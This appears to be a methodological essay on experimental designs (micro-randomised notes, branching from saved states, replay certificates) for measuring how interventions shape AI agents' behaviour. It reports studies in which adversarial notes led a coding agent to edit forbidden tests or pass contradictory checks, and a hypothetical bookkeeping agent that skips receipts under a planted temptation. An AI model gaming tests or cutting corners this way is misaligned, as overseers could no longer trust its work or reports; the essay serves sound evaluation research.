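This is the *causal excursion effect*, so called because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule. Everything before the current moment follows that schedule, so the effect depends on how often the trial sends messages. Lin and Qian point out that it doesn't compare always sending messages with never sending any.

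Some of these trials randomise among more than two options. In MARS, the options were no prompt, a prompt recommending a brief exercise in self-control, and a prompt recommending a more demanding one. An experimenter could similarly randomise the bookkeeping agent among no notice, the canteen notice and the ranking notice, which would also show the effect of adding any text at all.

### Three questions about one intervention

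Sawarni and colleagues differ from most of these health trials in one important respect. They measure the outcome only once, at the end of the run. An early intervention can therefore affect the outcome through everything the agent does afterwards, including how it responds to later interventions. To deal with this, they define the effect of one intervention as

b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h ].

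Here h is the history up to that moment, Y is the final outcome, 1 and 0 stand for intervening and not intervening now, and π is the rule for all later interventions. They call this difference a *blip*. The table uses their example, in which a customer-service agent proposes to cancel an order and the intervention is a review of the proposal.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Blip with randomised continuation | How much does reviewing this cancellation change the chance of success if coin tosses still decide about later reviews? |
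| Blip with no-treatment continuation | How much does it change the chance of success if there are no later reviews? |
| Policy gain | How much more often do runs succeed if every proposed cancellation gets a review than if nothing does? |

The experimenter can estimate the blip with randomised continuation from the coin tosses alone, because the later tosses in the data already follow the rule in its definition. The other two quantities are harder to estimate. If ten more tool calls follow, only one run in 1,024 will have no later reviews, which leaves very few runs to compare. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model of how the effect varies with the agent's history, and their estimates are reliable only if the model has the right form.

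A company that is considering a permanent ranking scheme would want the policy gain, which unfortunately needs the statistical model.

### Reviews of proposed tool calls

| Test environment | Agents | What the coin decides | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail (customer service in an online shop) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review of a proposed tool call, or none | 2,280 per agent |
| ToolSandbox (tasks on a simulated phone) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review of a proposed tool call, or none | 3,096 per agent |
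| ImpossibleBench (programming problems) | Qwen3.5 Flash | Adversarial or neutral note after a failed submission | 1,218 |

In the shop and phone tasks, a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the proposed call, replace it or ask the customer a question. In the shop, reviews helped GPT-5 nano both when it looked up information and when it changed records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing lookups was close to zero, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

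Sawarni and colleagues also tested their statistical model in the shop. They took nine rules, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else, and ran the GPT-5 nano agent another 456 times under each. For eight of the nine, the directly measured gain fell within the model's 95% interval. This is encouraging, but the intervals were fairly wide and the model had not been tested on misconduct.

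On the phone tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). There were 49 overlapping groups of calls, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as candidates for a separate trial.

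### Adversarial notes and forbidden test edits

The programming experiment is the most relevant to planted temptations because it measures misconduct. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts to write a program that passed a set of tests. Its instructions prohibited editing the tests but allowed it to stop and report that the tests contradicted each other. In half of the runs, the tests did contradict each other, so the model could not pass them honestly.

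After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin toss chose between a neutral note and an adversarial one. The adversarial note either told the agent it could change the tests or used text a model had written for that situation to encourage some other shortcut. The agent's instructions said that notes could not override the rules. A run counted as a violation if the software detected an edited test or the agent passed the contradictory check.

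| State of the run when the note arrived | Increase in violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% but not all tests passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to steer when it has few attempts left or only a few tests still fail. The evidence is stronger for failing tests. The two estimates for failing tests differ by 5.4 points, with an interval of about 1.4 to 9.4 if we treat them as independent, which is only roughly right because one run can contribute to both. The estimates for the first and fifth attempts differ by 6.1 points, but the interval runs from about −1 to 13.

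The comparison between attempts has two other weaknesses. First, runs end when the agent succeeds, reports the tests or breaks the rules, so the runs that reach a fifth failure are not a random sample of those that had a first. The coin makes the comparison of notes fair within each group of runs, but the groups themselves may differ. Second, the two estimates measure different things. A run that gets a neutral note after its first failure and then fails four more times has a 15 in 16 chance of getting at least one adversarial note later, which narrows the gap between the two conditions. The note after the fifth failure is the last, so the estimate there is the effect of that note alone.

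The neutral note is a good control for extra text, as the canteen notice is for the bookkeeping agent, and the agent can edit the tests whichever note it receives. But a note saying that the agent may change the tests is closer to bad advice than to a reward, and the agent may have taken it as permission despite its instructions. A note encouraging the agent to break a harmless rule, such as one about variable names, would help show how much of the effect comes from confusion about whose instructions to follow.

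### From many runs to one

The 9.4 points are an average over runs on different problems. The note could have produced this average by making every run slightly more likely to break the rules, or by causing about one run in ten to break them and leaving the rest unaffected.

A pooled result can still support a conclusion about a single run. Suppose that 5% of runs break the rules after a neutral fifth note and 14.4% after an adversarial one (the 5% is invented). If each run has a fixed response to each note, at most 5% of runs would break the rules after either note. The adversarial note therefore caused at least 65% of the violations that followed it (9.4 out of 14.4). An investigator who knew nothing else about one of these violations could conclude that the note probably caused it. But investigators usually know more about a run, such as whether the agent had already been looking for a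 way to edit the tests, and they can't work out from the pooled figure how that changes the probability.

The method can't simply be applied to one long run. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the runs are independent, and they calculate the standard error from differences between them:

SE = √[ n/(n − 1) × Σ uᵢ² ],

where n is the number of runs and uᵢ is the contribution of run i to the error. With n = 1 the formula divides by zero. Thousands of decision points in that run wouldn't help, because they would all share one final outcome. Lin and Qian likewise assume independent participants, even though their trials randomise each person many times.

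To use a single run, the experimenter would need to measure an outcome after every decision, as in the health trials. They would also have to calculate the uncertainty from the random assignment, as Bojinov and Shephard's estimator and randomisation tests do, rather than from differences between runs. The result would apply only to that run and not to the model in general.

The accounting program logs whether the bookkeeping agent opens the receipt for each invoice, which makes this a suitable outcome to measure. The agent handles 2,000 invoices over 40 days, and a coin flip would determine whether the notice appears above each one. If the agent skips 22% of receipts with the notice and 4% without it, the difference of 18 percentage points has a standard error of only about 1.5 points.

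This precision is misleading if the notice has a lingering effect. Suppose the agent skips 22% of receipts when the notice appeared with the current invoice or any of the previous three, and 4% otherwise. When the current invoice has no notice, there is only a 1 in 8 chance that the previous three also had none, so the agent still skips 19.75% of receipts on invoices without the notice. The measured effect falls to 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. An experiment with 2,000 coin tosses would probably fail to detect the effect of a notice that raises misconduct from 4% to 22%.

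A biased coin works much better. If the notice appears with only one invoice in ten, an invoice without it has a 73% chance of following three others without it. The measured effect is then about 13 points, with a standard error of about three. The agent and the notice haven't changed, which shows why Lin and Qian insist that the excursion effect depends on the trial's schedule. Even a biased coin fails if the agent keeps permanent notes in a memory store.

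### Two continuations from one saved state

An experimenter can sometimes run the same day twice with a software agent, once with a treatment and once without it, which is impossible with a human patient. The experimenter saves the context, memory store, files and environment at the end of day 14, then starts one copy with the notice and another without it. Neither of these restored branches carries any memory of what happened in the other. The branch without the notice needs no washout, because its copy of the agent never saw that day's notice.

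Running only the branch without the notice and comparing it with what the live agent did is a mistake, as *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows. The paper tests whether one model can repair another's failed run by changing a single action. The runs take place in a simulated back office, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and adjusts stock. The software restores the environment to just before a chosen step and carries out the proposed correction in place of the original action. The original agent then continues alone, and this continuation is repeated five times.

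They also run a *paired placebo*, in which the software restores the same state, repeats the agent's own original action and again lets the agent continue five times. The score is

success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action.

Canale and Soulis studied 62 failed runs, selected partly because the agent seldom recovered when they restarted it early on. As a placebo, they repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and the agent still completed the task 27.7% of the time. Because all the original runs had failed, comparing against them would have made even a useless correction appear to produce this success rate. The best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63).

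In one case, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email confirming it. It issued its last refund at step 42 and sent a faulty email at step 43. One model proposed changing the refund amount at step 42, but none of the five continuations with that change succeeded. Three of five succeeded with the original refund, so the proposed change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. The agent probably recovered in those three because it hadn't yet written the email at step 42 and had another chance to get it right.

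For a planted temptation, the placebo is a branch in which the notice appears exactly as it did in the live run. Suppose the agent skipped 17 of 50 receipts (34%) on day 15, and the experimenter picked that day because it was the worst. If the notice makes the agent skip 22% on average, we would expect about 34% on the worst of 20 notice days. Branches with the notice would average about 22%, and branches without it would average 4%. The effect is therefore 18 points, whereas comparing the live day with the branches without the notice would give 30.

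With 20 branches of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points. With five of each, it would be about three points, which is precise enough to detect an effect this large but not a small one. The estimate also applies only to one moment in one agent's history. An agent saved on day 3, before it had written any notes about the job, might respond quite differently.

A change that works doesn't necessarily reverse the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy might repair the run, but so might correcting the payment. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent may cut corners only when the notice is up *and* its memory store recommends a shortcut. Removing either the notice or the memory note from a branch would then stop the misconduct. Both are causes, so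 an experimenter who tests only the notice will miss the other one.

### Measuring how faithful a restored copy is

All this assumes that the copy matches the agent and environment at the moment of saving. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should check this and report a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between the restored copy and a reference run. Many explanations of agents' failures come from people or models that read a finished log and name a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to change that part, continue from a restored state and see whether the behaviour changes, or to use an estimator that others have already validated in this way.

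Their own test shows how a reasonable check can fail. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Each restored snapshot had the same digital fingerprint as the original. A fixed program, with no language model, then continued from five copies of each state. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

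The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong place in the sequence. They had the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original. They would not have noticed the problem from the final results alone, because the program retried each tool until it worked and finished with the same grade every time.

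The exact sequence of tool failures hardly matters when estimating the average effect of a notice, as long as it varies between branches. An experimenter who starts 20 branches from the same position in the random sequence may get the same tool failures in every branch and mistake this for stable behaviour. The random seed should therefore vary, preferably with each seed used for one branch with the notice and one without.

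A failed restore that goes unnoticed would be a more serious error. In another simulated environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the saved database files back into place, but the software silently kept using the databases it already had in memory. With the bookkeeping agent, such an error could carry a shortcut script or altered record from one branch into the next, and the experimenter would wrongly believe that the branches were independent.

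How closely a restored copy must match the live run depends on what the experiment claims. If both branches start from the same copy, comparing them fairly shows what the notice does to that copy, even if it differs slightly from the live run. A claim about the live run also requires evidence that the copy behaves like it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate of fidelity in the earlier replay methods they reviewed. *ReplayRCA* partly meets this need, since its software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical. This verifies the path to the restored state but not the continuation from it.

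Restored and live behaviour may be impossible to match exactly if another company hosts the model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests with the same random seed, none of four calls to a hosted model gave the same answer, while all 34 calls to a server they controlled did. Four calls is a very small sample, but the result agrees with other work they cite on inconsistent model output. For hosted models, they recommend showing that restored and live behaviour agree on average, within a margin chosen in advance.

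A single live run limits how small that margin can be. Suppose the live agent skipped 22% of receipts over days 11 to 20, when it handled 500 invoices. Even if every invoice is independent, that figure has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. A standard equivalence test at the 5% level then can't establish agreement within three points, however many branches the experimenter runs. It can establish agreement within five points, but with ten branches covering the same ten days, their average would have to be within about 1.8 points of the live figure.

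### The history the agent reads and the world it works in

An experimenter who restores an agent can change what it reads about the past, or can restore an earlier state and let events unfold differently. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, these two methods answer different questions. Editing the history while leaving the world unchanged measures the direct effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the total effect of an event, the experimenter has to start the branches before it happened, or change both the history and the world to match.

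One earlier experiment changed what agents read about the past. Agents playing repeated games read invented records of cooperation in place of many of their real ones, and one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Another experiment changed the program that coding agents had to work on. They fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each stage began with a correct version of the program, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work.

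Here is how the difference might look for the bookkeeping agent on day 21, after ten days with the notice. The figures are invented.

| Branch | History the agent reads | Files, scripts and suppliers | Receipts skipped on day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored on day 20, unchanged | Includes the notice and the shortcuts | As the agent left them | 15% |
| Restored on day 20, history edited | Describes ten ordinary days | As the agent left them | 9% |
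| Restored on day 10, notice never posted | Ten ordinary days that really happened | As they would be without the notice | 4% |

The notice accounts for 11 of the 15 points. Editing the history removes six of those 11, and the other five presumably come from sources such as a bulk-approval script or a supplier who keeps asking for early payment.

The edited branch is the least trustworthy of the three. Its history describes an agent that opened every receipt, but the accounting log shows more than 100 receipts that nobody opened. No real run could have reached that combination, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp call it *off-support*. If the agent checks the log, it may become confused, spend the day opening old receipts or conclude that someone has tampered with its memory. Any of these reactions could have affected the 9%. The branch that starts on day 10 avoids the problem but takes ten extra days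 of work for every copy.

### When branches can replace a reversal

If the whole company is a simulation, the experimenter controls the model and restoration is accurate, there is little reason to use ABAB to measure the notice's effect. ABAB compares days 11 to 20 with days 21 to 30, so the experimenter has to assume that the two periods are otherwise alike. Branching compares two runs of days 11 to 20, one with the notice and one without, so a month-end rush or a batch of difficult invoices affects both. The behaviour doesn't have to return to baseline, and if the agent deletes its audit log in one branch, the log still exists in the other.

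Repeated phases also give an agent practice at recognising a planted temptation. Branches started from a saved state avoid this. The experimenter can test whether removing the notice on day 21 would help by saving the run on day 20, then removing the notice in some branches and keeping it in the others. If both kinds of branch behave alike, the notice may have had a lasting effect or none at all. To find out which, the experimenter has to start the branches from the state saved on day 10, before the notice went up, and post it in only half of them.

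One objection to branching is its cost. Comparing a permanent notice with no notice on day 40, using five branches of each kind, would take 400 agent-days, ten times as many as one ABAB run. Running the simulation faster than real time and the branches in parallel can shorten the experiment, but someone still has to pay for the model calls. Measuring the notice's immediate effect costs much less, since it needs only one day from each branch.

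The stronger objection is that many agents work in environments that nobody can copy. On a live website, prices and pages will have changed by the time the branches start. Running both branches at once keeps the comparison fair only if the agents only read pages. If one agent buys the last item in stock, the other finds it sold out. Saved copies of the web pages help until an agent in one branch opens a page that the live agent never visited.

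People are even harder to reset. If the agent in one branch asks a supplier for more time and the agent in the other promises payment tomorrow, the experimenter can't send both emails to the same supplier and get two independent replies. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) allow experimenters to replay recorded human decisions but warn against using them to infer how a person would have responded to something else. A recorded reply therefore no longer applies once the agent in a branch writes a different email.

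A second model can play the supplier, but the way it plays the role then affects the result. Wang and colleagues note that a simulated person who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. They recommend checking simulated people against real ones or reporting how much the conclusion changes with different simulations. For the bookkeeping agent, the experimenter could repeat the branches with a patient supplier and an impatient one. If the notice raises misconduct by 18 points with one supplier and by 2 points with the other, the experimenter can't tell from the simulation how the notice affects misconduct with the company's real suppliers.

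The model provider may also have changed something that isn't in the saved files. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that models served over the internet change over time. If the provider updates the model between the live run and the branches, the comparison measures how the new model responds to the old model's history. Running all the notice branches on Monday and the others on Tuesday would be worse, because an update on Monday night could look like an effect of the notice. Alternating the two kinds of branch prevents that, but branches run after an update still use the new model.

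Restoring an agent without restoring the world around it can be dangerous. If the agent paid an invoice on day 15, a copy restored to the end of day 14 has no record of the payment and may pay again if it still has access to the real bank. Even in an isolated copy, the agent would realise that something is wrong if its inbox held messages from a later date. If suspicion makes it more careful in both branches, the comparison will understate the temptation's effect.

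A reversal or staggered start in the live run is still useful in all these cases, because the suppliers and websites are real and the agent's history matches what happened to them. Both designs require assumptions about carryover and other changes over time, but a branch with simulated suppliers also requires assumptions.

The company could also combine the two methods. It could save the bookkeeping agent every evening and let isolated copies work through the next day's invoices, half of them with the ranking notice and half with the canteen notice. It would then discard the copies, and the live agent would never see either notice. This would show how the agent's response to the offer changes as its memory store fills up. But to find out what happens when a real supplier gets used to early payment, the company would have to post the notice in the live run, on dates chosen at random.
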